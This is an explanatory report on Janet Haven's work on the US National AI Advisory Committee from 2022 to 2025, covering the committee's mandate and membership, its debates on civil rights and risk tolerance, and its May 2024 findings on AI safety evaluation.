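# Janet Haven on the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022–2025

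## What was the National AI Advisory Committee, and how did Janet Haven join it?

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a body of outside experts that advises the US President and the White House on AI. It cannot make rules or direct any agency. Congress created the committee, and the Secretary of Commerce chooses its members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers it. Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, was one of its first 27 members and served from April 2022 to April 2025.

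### Legal basis and founding dates

The committee's legal basis is section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act launched the National AI Initiative, a federal programme whose purposes include US leadership in AI research, trustworthy AI and a workforce prepared for the technology. Congress passed the Act as one division of the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed. The U.S. Code (2020) dates the law to 1 January 2021, the day Congress completed its override of the veto, so accounts in which Trump signed the Act are mistaken.

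Sources also disagree on when the committee began, largely because the process took sixteen months. HSToday, a homeland security news outlet, dates its establishment to September 2021. The committee's own publications, including NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), date it to April 2022. September 2021 is the correct legal date. A Commerce Department official signed the founding document, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, on 13 September 2021, and the charter "hereby establishes" the committee. The Secretary appointed the members in April 2022, and they first met on 4 May 2022.

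The committee started too slowly to meet its first reporting deadline. Section 5104, codified as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, required it to report to the President and Congress within a year of the Act's enactment. When the deadline came on 1 January 2022, the committee had a charter but no members. It published its first report in May 2023.

### What the committee could and could not do

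Congress listed thirteen topics for the committee's advice, starting with US competitiveness. Others include the state of AI science (explicitly including "progress toward artificial general intelligence"), the effects of AI on workers, the use of AI in government and cooperation with allies. Two topics gave the committee a legal basis for considering the concerns Haven brought. One is whether the Initiative adequately addresses ethical, legal, safety and other societal issues. The other is "accountability and legal rights", which covers the oversight of AI systems, responsibility when an AI system breaks existing law, and the balance between innovation and individual rights. Congress also ordered a separate subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, whose topics include bias and facial recognition.

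Under its charter, the committee functions "solely as an advisory body". It must report to the President and ten committees of Congress at least once every three years, through the Secretary of Commerce. Section 5104 does not require the President or Congress to reply to the report or act on it.

The committee works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside advice to the executive branch. The law generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and open their records to inspection. The first meeting was webcast, and anyone could send in written comments; the committee had received 51 by March 2023. Under the same law, a designated federal officer, in this case a NIST employee, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, attends throughout and may adjourn when that serves the public interest. The charter set a minimum of two meetings a year, but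 NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's web page, lists 22 meetings up to September 2024.

Congress exempted the committee from the clause under which advisory bodies normally expire, so it continues unless Congress ends it, though its charter needs periodic renewal. The renewed version, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), capped membership at 35 and raised the estimated annual operating cost from about $300,000 to about $750,000. The committee still formally exists. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, still invited nominations but listed no upcoming meetings.

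### The first 27 members

The Commerce Department called for nominations in September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline, according to the committee's Year 1 Report, NAIAC (2023). Officials then vetted candidates for security and conflicts of interest. Candidates had to certify that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. Members serve three-year terms without pay, and the Secretary may grant a second term.

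The U.S. Department of Commerce published the list of appointees with their employers. Sorted by sector, it comes out as follows.

| Sector | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 12 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Workday |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA: The Software Alliance |
| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
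| Nonprofits and civil society | 6 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Labour | 1 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute |

Industry and its trade association thus held 13 of 27 seats, one short of a majority, and organised labour held one. The six nonprofits were a mixed group. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, which works on bias in AI, chaired the committee. Yll Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project had previously run the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In section 5104, Congress had named civil rights organisations, disability rights organisations and federal laboratories among the places members' perspectives should come from. None of the 27 worked at a federal laboratory, a disability rights organisation or a long-established civil rights group. The Department did not appoint serving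 federal employees, which partly explains the absence of laboratory staff.

Counting members by employer is a limited measure of influence. The Secretary chose members in their individual capacity, as "special government employees", not as delegates of their employers. Federal ethics law barred them from deliberating or voting on matters in which they or their employers had a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applied. Members' opinions also did not simply follow their sector. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an AI start-up, became Haven's closest collaborator on rights. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) urged the United States to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns". This was aimed at national policy and the committee's priorities, and they did not complain about how the Secretary had allocated seats.

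The committee's membership changed during Haven's term. Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned in October 2022 to take a post at the U.S. Department of Commerce, which left 26 members at the time of the Year 1 Report. By May 2024 there were 23. The department later announced four more, whose terms began in September 2024.

### Haven's appointment and background

Data & Society announced Haven's appointment on 14 April 2022. The institute studies how data and automated technologies affect society, especially historically marginalised groups. Haven's job there includes making sure empirical evidence reaches the people who build and govern those technologies.

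Haven had worked in technology, grant-making and research management. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), she said she graduated in the mid-1990s and moved to Central Europe to see its political changes at first hand, just as the commercial internet arrived. She worked in technology start-ups there and stayed in the region for more than fifteen years, according to her Data & Society biography, *Janet Haven*. She then spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, an international grant-making network, where she oversaw funding on technology, human rights and governance.

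On joining, Haven said in Data & Society's *Janet Haven Appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee* (2022) that her aim was an "inclusive, equitable AI policy agenda that ensures meaningful democratic control over artificial intelligence". The government's announcement had a different emphasis. Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, linked responsible AI to strategic competition with China. Alondra Nelson, then head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke of ethical development, jobs and the protection of civil rights. Haven's aim went further, to giving the public a say in how AI develops as well as protection from its harms, which the committee could argue for but had no binding powers to bring about.

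### Haven's roles

Haven did not hold a chair position in the first year. Every member sat on two working groups, which gathered evidence and drafted text for the full committee. Haven served on Leadership in Trustworthy AI, led by Victoria Espinel of the software trade association BSA, and Leadership in Research and Development, led by Ayanna Howard of Ohio State and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft.

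The committee reorganised after its first report. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, published in June 2023, listed nine new focus areas, including Rights-Respecting AI. Haven and O'Sullivan co-chaired that working group. Its other two members were Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and Frank Pasquale, a law professor. All four had signed the 2023 statement on rights, so the group began with an agreed position.

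By April 2024 the committee had cut its working groups to five. Haven now chaired Safety, Trust, and Rights with Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The members were O'Sullivan, Llorens and Paula Goldman of Salesforce. The group covered workers' rights, AI safety methods, data governance and the tools needed for audits and impact assessments (structured studies of whom an AI system may harm, and how). Data & Society's biography of Haven calls the group "Rights, Trust, and Safety", as did the committee's web page by January 2025. The biography also says she chaired the group, without mentioning her two co-chairs.

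The 2024 group's texts are weaker evidence of Haven's own views than the 2023 group's, because they had to satisfy three people from large technology companies, while the 2023 texts came from four people who already agreed. The 2024 texts are perhaps better evidence of what the wider committee would accept.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint

Much of the committee's argument about rights depended on two federal documents, both new at the time. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. It is a guide for organisations that want to find, measure and manage the risks of AI systems at every stage of design and use. The framework leaves each organisation to set its own "risk tolerance", the level of risk it will accept, within applicable laws and guidelines. If risks become unacceptable, NIST advises stopping development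 and deployment safely until the organisation can manage them.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022. It approaches the subject from the side of the people whom automated systems affect, and sets out five protections that they should have:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified unequal treatment or impact, on grounds such as race or sex, produced by an automated system
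- data privacy
- notice that an automated system is in use, with an explanation
- a human alternative

Neither document was enforceable, as Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) pointed out. They could still conflict in practice, because an agency could follow the AI RMF faithfully and choose a tolerance for risk that left people with less protection than the Blueprint described.

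### The committee's kinds of text

The committee published documents under several labels, which carry very different weight. NIST's archive list, *NAIAC* (2025), divides them into 19 that contain recommendations and 14 that NIST classes as "non-decisional".

Recommendations have the most authority. Under the charter, working groups and subcommittees may not send advice directly to the President, the Secretary or NIST. The full committee must first deliberate on their recommendations and adopt them, so a recommendation is the committee's formal advice, whoever drafted it.

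Findings come next. They describe an issue or present evidence without formally asking the government to act, and NIST groups them with non-decisional material, along with statements and records of expert panels. Below findings are explanatory papers by a few members, which are non-decisional in the strict sense and carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the full committee's views.

One of Haven's own projects passed through two of these stages. In September 2023 the committee discussed *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on civil rights and risk tolerance that was then the opinion of four members. In October the whole committee issued three recommendations to federal agencies under almost the same title, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (NAIAC, 2023). The labels were not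 applied consistently, though. The committee's second-year report lists the September paper as a finding, while NIST's archive lists it as a working group document.

NIST classifies the Year 1 Report as non-decisional, although it contains 24 recommended actions and presents "the consensus of the full Committee". The members added that the report did not necessarily reflect each member's complete opinion.

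Member perspectives have the least official standing. They are signed statements by individual members, printed at the back of the Year 1 Report, and the committee did not adopt them. Members who mentioned their seat in personal public statements had to include a disclaimer, so Data & Society's reprint of the 2023 statement opens with a long list of agencies its signatories did not speak for. Six of the report's seven perspectives have a single author and mostly praise the committee's work or expand on a topic the author favours. The seventh, by Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale, is the only one to call any part of the report "insufficient".

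## What did Haven argue about rights and accountability?

Haven argued that US policy on AI should start from people's civil and human rights, and that Congress should back those rights with new law. She and three other members made this case in April 2023, in response to the committee's first report. In October 2023, the full committee adopted only a narrower version, which relied on existing laws. It said that federal agencies that follow the AI RMF should set their risk tolerance at a level that protects civil rights.

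### The Year 1 Report

The committee discussed a draft of the report in public on 25 April 2023. The final version is dated May and was announced on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). The report has four themes, 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Examples of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
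| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Adopt the AI RMF; appoint a chief responsible AI officer; fund civil rights enforcement |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Fund sociotechnical research; build a national computing and data resource |
| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Train civil servants; ease immigration for technologists |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Promote the AI RMF abroad; set up a multilateral research institute |

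Most of the actions concern how the government organises, funds and staffs its AI work. Two matter most for the later argument about rights.

NAIAC asked the President to order at least three agencies to try the AI Risk Management Framework and report back within a year. It also wanted the government to encourage private companies to adopt the framework, for example through procurement policies and conditions on federal funding.

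The other is civil rights enforcement. The committee backed a Justice Department request for at least $4.45 million. At the time, the department's Civil Rights Division listed one attorney for its AI work and had asked for 24 full-time staff, including 15 attorneys. The committee said such cases are hard to bring because prosecutors have to show a court that discrimination is plausible, yet individuals and civil rights agencies often cannot see what data a company's tool uses or how its results differ between groups. It suggested that the government consider using civil investigative demands more widely. These compel a company to hand over information, and the department already uses them in antitrust cases.

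The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was much less prominent than the AI RMF. The committee's introduction lists "core beliefs" that follow the Blueprint's five protections almost item for item, and the proposed chief responsible AI officer would draw on both documents. But two of the 24 actions are specifically about spreading the AI RMF, and none is specifically about applying the Blueprint.

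### The four-member statement

Haven, O'Sullivan, Pasquale and Ballantyne objected to this imbalance in their member perspective, which Data & Society published on 24 April, the day before the committee met. They welcomed many of the recommendations as useful for "immediate needs", but complained that the committee had no set of core values that would hold as the technology changed. They had pressed the committee to build its work on a rights framework like the Blueprint, and they called a mere reference to it "insufficient".

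The committee suggested that agencies could require contractors to adopt the AI RMF or something similar. If it had used the Blueprint as its foundation, it would presumably also have asked whether a contractor's system gives people the Blueprint's protections.

The four then argued for legislation. They said AI companies had amassed an "immense concentration of money, data, compute, and talent", and that a growing field of research had already identified harms. They therefore welcomed executive orders and agency action but considered them insufficient. They wanted Congress to start with basic, comprehensive data privacy protections for "citizens and non-citizens alike". They did not explain why privacy should come first. A likely reason is that systems that score or sort people need personal data, so limits on data would affect many of them at once, whatever technique they use.

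Beyond privacy, the signatories wanted "participatory, public interest audits and impact assessments", with ways to reduce harm and provide a remedy to people who had been harmed. People affected by a system would help to examine it, and the examination would serve the public as well as the company that owns the system. In four paragraphs, the signatories did not say who would carry out the audits, what access auditors would have or who would pay.

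The committee had accepted part of this. Its report describes accountability, mitigation of harms and redress as conditions of public trust, and the committee asked agencies to include redress processes when they evaluate their own AI systems. The four went further and asked for comprehensive systems of accountability, starting with legislation.

They also listed gaps that the committee should fill:

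- **Criminal justice.** They called for the committee to correct its lack of attention to AI in the criminal legal system and to convene the law enforcement subcommittee "immediately".
- **Work.** They wanted new protections for workers, especially those in low-wage and precarious jobs, whom algorithmic systems increasingly hire, fire, monitor and manage.
- **Services.** They asked the committee to investigate AI systems that imitate people or operate unseen in care work, education, health care access, public benefits and housing.

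The committee's leaders largely conceded the first gap. Vogel and the vice chair, James Manyika of Google, told the President that the report did not address criminal justice. Vogel had approved creating the subcommittee in May 2022, but it had no members until April 2023, so the demand to convene it was close to being met when the statement appeared. The four ended by calling for more public deliberation, which Haven pursued in her later work on the committee.

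### The case for existing law and competitiveness

Other members had different priorities, though they did not respond to the statement directly. Four of them discussed the draft at a public event on 26 April (transcript in Brookings Institution, *The Future of AI*, 2023): Vogel, Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS, Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. All spoke as individuals. Neither Haven nor her co-signatories were on the panel.

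Townsend argued that although the technology is new, many of its potential harms are familiar and already covered by law, and that the government should see how existing laws apply before writing many new ones, because hasty rules could do as much damage as they prevent. Vogel made a similar argument in more legal detail. For example, disability law applies to a hiring decision whether a person or an AI system makes it, and contract and product liability law may settle other questions. Regulators should clarify these points before turning to the questions that need new rules.

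TechTarget reported that the committee was "treading carefully" and had proposed no new AI policies. That is fair if "policies" means rules for companies, but the draft did propose new offices, new spending and a pilot of the AI RMF. Government Technology's *National AI Committee* focused more on enforcement, saying that existing civil rights law can address some harms from algorithms but the federal units that enforce it need more resources.

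Members also made arguments about competitiveness. Sivasubramanian told the Brookings audience that US leadership would depend on talent, computing power and data, and called for investment in university education and research. Vogel wanted the government to support research, both to keep the country competitive and to widen access. In the Year 1 Report's member perspectives section, Sayan Chakraborty of Workday called for "balanced frameworks" that would build trust in AI while allowing innovation and keeping the US competitive.

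The two sides were closer than their emphasis suggests, since Townsend and Vogel did not rule out new law and Haven's group did not dismiss existing law. They disagreed about whether existing law is an adequate place to start. The committee's account of enforcement supports Haven's side, because a ban on discrimination is hard to enforce when nobody outside a company can see how its tool works. Investigative demands would help mainly once an agency had reason to investigate, while audits and impact assessments could produce evidence before anyone complained. But Haven's group did not answer Townsend's worry about badly designed rules, and it left the design of the audits open.

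An audience member at Brookings asked whether the committee had discussed repealing Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Vogel replied that legislation was outside the committee's mandate because its audience was the President and the White House. The same objection would apply to the demand for a privacy law, but it is not a strong one. The committee also wrote its report for members of Congress, and asked them to pass a law authorising the multilateral research institute, with at least $60 million over five years.

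Lack of agreement better explains the report's limits. When a student asked how the government would enforce any boundaries on AI, Vogel pointed to resources for enforcement and to vacant leadership posts. She added that this was "as much as we aligned on for the first year".

### From demand to formal advice

The same four members made up the Rights-Respecting AI working group. In the paper that the committee discussed on 12 September, they no longer asked for a new foundation. They started from the AI RMF, which the committee had already endorsed. Haven and colleagues reasoned as follows:

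1. The committee has recommended that the federal government adopt the AI RMF.
2. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no established guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable level for themselves.
3. A federal agency that adopts the framework must therefore decide how much risk it will accept, just as a company would.
4. The federal government has a duty to protect civil rights, and adopting a risk framework does not relax that duty.
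5. Agencies must therefore protect civil rights when they set their tolerance and decide which risks are unacceptable.

The history of civil rights law supports the fourth step. The group traced the duty from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 through the Fourteenth Amendment to the civil rights and voting laws of the 1960s and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The rest of the committee should have found the first three steps easy to accept, since they follow from the committee's own recommendation and the text of the AI RMF.

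A rule on risk tolerance could make a difference even where civil rights law already applies. Before an agency deploys a system, it usually cannot be sure whether the system will discriminate, so it has to decide how large a chance of discrimination it will accept and how much evidence it needs. A sceptic could call the argument redundant because civil rights law is itself an established guideline that no agency may lawfully choose to break, but a legal ban on discrimination does not fully settle those questions.

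In October the full committee adopted three recommendations. NAIAC advised federal agencies to take these steps:

1. Set risk tolerance so that AI is not used in ways that violate civil rights. An agency may use the "best available technology" to minimise the risk, or decide not to use AI at all.
2. Define what algorithmic discrimination and similar harms look like in the agency's own field, with examples and with guidance for private companies.
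3. Acquire the technical capacity to investigate and enforce. Regulators should consider a specialised office, staffed by sociotechnical researchers, ethicists, computer scientists, technologists and lawyers.

The committee also wrote that a policy of protecting civil rights means enforcing existing civil rights law against private companies, so its advice covered more than the government's own systems. The advice did not include the April statement's demands for new legislation, data privacy protections, public-interest audits, impact assessments or redress. The committee took its priority from Haven's group and its method of applying existing law from the position that Townsend and Vogel had defended. This combination may be why a committee with many industry members could accept the advice.

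### An example: screening tenants

Housing is an example of how the three recommendations would work together. The Year 1 Report cites a Fair Housing Act case about whether software that scores rental applicants discriminates against Black and Hispanic applicants. The Justice Department was not a party to the case but filed a brief, called a statement of interest.

Suppose a federal housing agency is considering similar software for subsidised flats. Under the second recommendation, the agency first defines the harm. It might decide that a tool discriminates if it wrongly rejects reliable tenants of one race more often than those of another, without a good justification. The agency then tests its options on past tenants known to have paid their rent.

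| Option | Reliable white tenants rejected | Reliable Black tenants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 6 in 100 | 12 in 100 |
| Tool B | 6 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Caseworkers without AI | 7 in 100 | 8 in 100 |

If the agency treated the AI RMF only as a management process, it might record the gap in Tool A's results, judge it tolerable and buy the tool because it is cheap. The first recommendation makes that choice hard to defend, because Tool B cuts the rejection gap from six percentage points to two. The agency must still decide whether it can tolerate a two-point gap. If not, it can leave the work to caseworkers, whose decisions in this example also differ by race, but by less. The third recommendation concerns the staff who would run such tests and investigate private landlords who use Tool A.

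### Two weaknesses in the argument

The phrase "best available technology" fits awkwardly with the committee's rule that AI "cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights". The committee allowed agencies to minimise the risk of violations, which implies that some risk will remain. The two positions are compatible if the rule is about outcomes and the minimising is about uncertainty beforehand. They also fit discrimination law on unequal impact, where a court may ask whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Choosing a more discriminatory tool over an available alternative could therefore count against the agency.

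An agency could mistake the best product on the market for one that is good enough. The committee foresaw this, but wrote only that agencies "may elect" to use no AI. That is weaker than the AI RMF's advice to stop when risks are unacceptable, which the September paper had quoted. The committee also set no threshold and gave the people affected no way to challenge an agency's choice. Each agency would judge its own tolerance, and the audits and redress in the April statement could have checked that kind of discretion.

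The other weakness is the appeal to citizenship. In April the four asked for protection for citizens and non-citizens alike, but in September they based civil rights on national citizenship. In October the committee also called civil rights "constitutive" of US citizenship. The September paper describes the Fourteenth Amendment as guaranteeing equal protection to "all U.S. citizens", but the amendment, which the paper quotes in a footnote, extends it to "any person" within a state's jurisdiction.

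The citizenship rationale was unnecessary, because Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, on which the committee relied, protects any "person in the United States". The October recommendations mostly refer to "people's civil rights", so their wording does not exclude non-citizens. But the rationale could still do harm if an agency that screens visa or asylum applications used it to argue for a looser tolerance. Non-citizens are the main subjects of these screening systems, and they cannot vote for the officials who run them.

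### The May 2024 recommendation on data and privacy

The housing example assumes that the agency knows each tenant's race. Federal agencies often lack such data, a problem the full committee addressed in NAIAC's *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024). Haven is among the members listed at the front, but the list doesn't show who drafted the text. Daniel Ho's individual influence is the clearest, because the committee relied repeatedly on research he co-wrote on the trade-off between privacy and detecting bias.

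Two laws cause much of the difficulty. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the personal information that agencies may collect and share, and the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires a lengthy review of new data collection. Of 25 agencies that published plans on racial equity, 21 cited a lack of demographic data as a barrier. Until 2022, some officials in food and farm programmes guessed participants' race by looking at them.

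The committee described four ways to get better data, each with a drawback:

- Surveys limit the risk of misuse, but few people may respond.
- Questions on application forms reach more people, but may put some off applying.
- Linking records avoids new collection, but needs technical infrastructure and must comply with the Privacy Act.
- Statistical estimates of race or ethnicity use existing data, but can introduce errors of their own.

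This complicates the April statement's demand for privacy law. A privacy rule that stops an agency from collecting data on race can also stop the agency from finding out whether its software discriminates. A privacy law could address this, for example by permitting collection for testing under strict safeguards, but the four had not discussed the problem. NAIAC recommended that agencies weigh the privacy and misuse risks of each assessment against its value. It also suggested faster approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, including a "generic clearance" that lets an agency run a series of similar surveys after one full review.

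## How did Haven bring civil society and social research into the committee's work?

Haven's clearest contribution was a public meeting on AI safety on 5 March 2024. Her working group planned the meeting, and she opened it and moderated the first panel. Researchers who study the social effects of technology spoke alongside people from AI companies, and the committee drew on their statements in a paper that defined AI safety broadly. The committee also held many briefings with civil rights groups and unions. Haven had called for more public engagement of this kind, but there is little evidence that she arranged those briefings.

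### The call for public debate

In April 2023, Haven and three other committee members ended their joint statement by calling for "much more public engagement and public deliberation" over the next two years. They wrote that the committee's members disagreed about how to govern AI and that the public deserved to see those differences, assess them and add their own voices.

The four also had a tactical reason. They believed that members who wanted more focus on human and civil rights, including workers' rights, could achieve it through public debate. They had just failed to persuade the committee to build its work on the Blueprint, and presumably expected more support from people outside the committee.

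Other members also wanted more outside input. At the Brookings Institution event that week, Susan Gonzales of AIandYou said she looked forward to getting feedback from other stakeholders in the committee's second year.

### Outside criticism of the committee's openness

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit that trains AI policy advocates, had been complaining since October 2022 that the committee was not open enough. In a letter that month, CAIDP accused the committee of failing to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The group asked the committee to post its documents, give the public a meaningful chance to take part, and set up the overdue law enforcement subcommittee.

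CAIDP also objected to NIST's plan to hire a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose tasks included drafting the committee's reports. Under the plan, the members still had to review and approve the drafts.

After the letter, the committee posted the four public comments on its October meeting. CAIDP separately complained that the committee had answered none of the more than 20 questions the public submitted at one open meeting. The claim that the committee broke the law is CAIDP's own, but its complaints about missing documents and unanswered questions are specific, and the committee's later posting of the comments suggests that at least one was justified.

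In March 2023, CAIDP (2023) asked for a chance to comment on the draft of the committee's first report. It cited the federal task force on AI research, which had taken comments on its interim report for five weeks, received 24 responses and held a listening session. Outsiders had at most a few weeks between the advisory committee's public draft and its final version.

CAIDP's letter also urged the committee to recommend putting the Blueprint into law. Seven weeks later, Haven and her three co-signatories made a similar call for rights-based legislation.

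### The briefings from June 2023

The committee held four briefings in June 2023 with 27 speakers from civil society and the labour movement.

| Date | Speakers | Organisations included |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 6 | National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), National Fair Housing Alliance, American Association of People with Disabilities |
| 22 June | 8 | American Civil Liberties Union, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology |
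| 27 June | 6 | Black in AI, LatinX in AI, Queer in AI |
| 27 June | 7 | AFL-CIO, Communications Workers of America, American Federation of Teachers |

These sessions partly made up for the lack of such civil rights and disability rights groups among the members, though the speakers had no vote. The committee drew on the sessions in its *Findings*, released in November 2023. It concluded, in general terms, that AI could bring marginalised communities economic opportunities if they had equal access to the necessary resources, but could also harm them by amplifying existing biases. Because these were findings, they included no recommendations for government action.

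Public sessions became more frequent after the committee's first year. NAIAC's meeting list has four entries for that year and 14 from June 2023 to early May 2024, including at least one for the law enforcement subcommittee. The subjects included copyright, education, open-source AI and help for workers whose jobs AI changes. NAIAC named the speakers in its second-year report but not the members who arranged each session. The sessions with a documented link to Haven were held in February and March 2024.

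Debate among the members themselves is harder to find. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record some from 22 February, when the committee considered four texts from the law enforcement subcommittee. Reggie Townsend of SAS asked whether one proposal, which would reduce the number of AI tools that police agencies could leave out of public inventories, might hinder their work. Subcommittee members replied that the inventories disclose very little about each tool. The minutes record how each member voted, and Haven approved all four texts subject to edits. Nobody voted against any of them, so the results did not reflect the disagreement that the public could hear in the meeting.

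### The AI safety meeting of 5 March 2024

Haven's working group, Safety, Trust, and Rights, organised a panel on data transparency at the same February meeting. The speakers discussed what AI developers should disclose about their training data, and how to do so without exposing patients or other people in the data. The group was also planning a session on how to define and test for AI safety.

The timing mattered because the government was setting up a new institution for AI safety. On 30 October 2023, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The following month, NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute to work on safety standards and evaluation. If the institute defined safety as preventing technical failures in advanced models, it could leave out much of the discrimination and workplace harm that Haven's group cared about.

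Haven gave the opening remarks at the online meeting and moderated the first panel. In one version of the agenda, NAIAC (2024) titled it "What do we test for in AI Safety?". In another, NAIAC (2024) changed this to "Scoping 'safety' in AI", which puts the definition before the choice of tests. The seven speakers were:

- Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Mozilla and UC Berkeley
- Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon University
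- Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum, an industry body
- Arvind Narayanan, Princeton University
- Julia Angwin, founder of the news organisation Proof News
- Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director
- Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Brown University

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, moderated the second panel, on methods and organisational practice. Its eight speakers included Tamara Kneese, who ran Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, William Isaac of Google DeepMind, Angela Jiang of OpenAI and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The others were Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School, Madhulika Srikumar of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon and Yejin Choi of the University of Washington.

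Only three of the 15 speakers came from AI companies or their industry body, while industry had held almost half of the committee's original seats. The Federal Register (2024) notice announced about twenty minutes for reading out comments that members of the public had emailed by the previous afternoon, but neither version of the agenda has a slot for them.

NAIAC's May 2024 paper on AI safety, *Findings & Recommendations*, cites the speakers point by point and so records part of what they argued. Kroll and Raji drew on older engineering disasters, whose causes included bureaucracy and human decisions as well as faulty technology. Conitzer warned that people may trust an algorithm too much to notice its mistakes. Choi said that alignment, the effort to make a system's outputs match its designers' intentions, had proved hard to measure.

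Kneese, Bogen and Meserole all argued that technical fixes alone are unlikely to be enough, even though Meserole represented an industry body and Kneese and Bogen worked for nonprofits that often criticise the industry. Angwin reported finding little evidence that companies test their models for effects on society, but the committee cited Jiang's statement as evidence to the contrary.

### The May 2024 paper

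The paper lists six contributors from the working group: Haven, O'Sullivan, Daniel Ho, and three members from Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM. A quorum of the committee reviewed and approved it, so it is collective advice. It contains three findings.

**AI safety has technical and sociotechnical sides.** A sociotechnical approach considers an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions that build and use it. The committee's example of a technical failure is a self-driving car that doesn't recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. A system can also cause harm while working as designed, for example when a criminal uses a language model to write convincing phishing emails. The committee's view of AI safety covered simple and advanced systems, near-term and long-term risks, and harms ranging from discrimination to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes.

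**AI safety needs more empirical research.** The committee cited an estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that safety makes up only 2% of AI research. Even red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had no agreed best practices and no standards for disclosing results.

**Safety needs a wider range of methods.** According to the committee, 86% of generative AI evaluations tested a system's capabilities, and few looked at how people interact with it or how it affects society. The committee took this figure from a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, and from Isaac's statement.

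In the 86% figure, "capability" covers what a system produces when evaluators test it in isolation, so a test of whether a chatbot writes stereotyped text could count. The figure therefore does not show that evaluators were ignoring bias in favour of catastrophic risks. It is also based on a count of evaluations in 2023 and does not measure their quality or cost.

Suppose an agency wants software that helps caseworkers decide benefit claims. A capability test would measure the software's accuracy on old claims. A test of human interaction would check whether caseworkers using it catch its errors. A study of its wider effects might find, a year after launch, that eligible people had stopped applying. The software could do well on the capability test and still fail claimants in ways that test doesn't measure.

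The committee made two recommendations:

1. The AI Safety Institute should treat safety as an "expansive field" and develop rigorous evaluation standards for near-term and long-term risks, simple automated decision systems and advanced models, and technical failures and effects on society.
2. The federal government should use the safety practices it already has, such as impact assessments, red-teaming and public participation. It should also provide substantial funding for research on evaluation, especially sociotechnical methods.

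### The overlap with Data & Society's research

NIST had asked for public comments on its duties under the executive order. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024), submitted on 2 February, made seven recommendations. Several resemble points in the committee's paper from three months later.

| Topic | Data & Society, February 2024 | Committee, May 2024 |
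|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define the risks of generative AI "in an expansive manner" | Treat AI safety as an "expansive field" |
| Approach | Preserve and expand the AI RMF's sociotechnical focus | Assess the social systems around AI as well as the technology |
| Red-teaming | Useful only alongside impact assessments, audits and public consultation | Useful, but technical methods alone are likely insufficient |
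| Evidence | Quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods | Both quantitative and qualitative assessments |
| Expertise | Include social scientists, ethnographers, lawyers and labour advocates | Include the social sciences and humanities |

Data & Society's research reached the committee's text most directly through Kneese's testimony. Her statement is the only source the committee cited for its points about qualitative assessment and multidisciplinary expertise. Haven co-chaired the group that planned the meeting, but the agenda does not show who chose the speakers.

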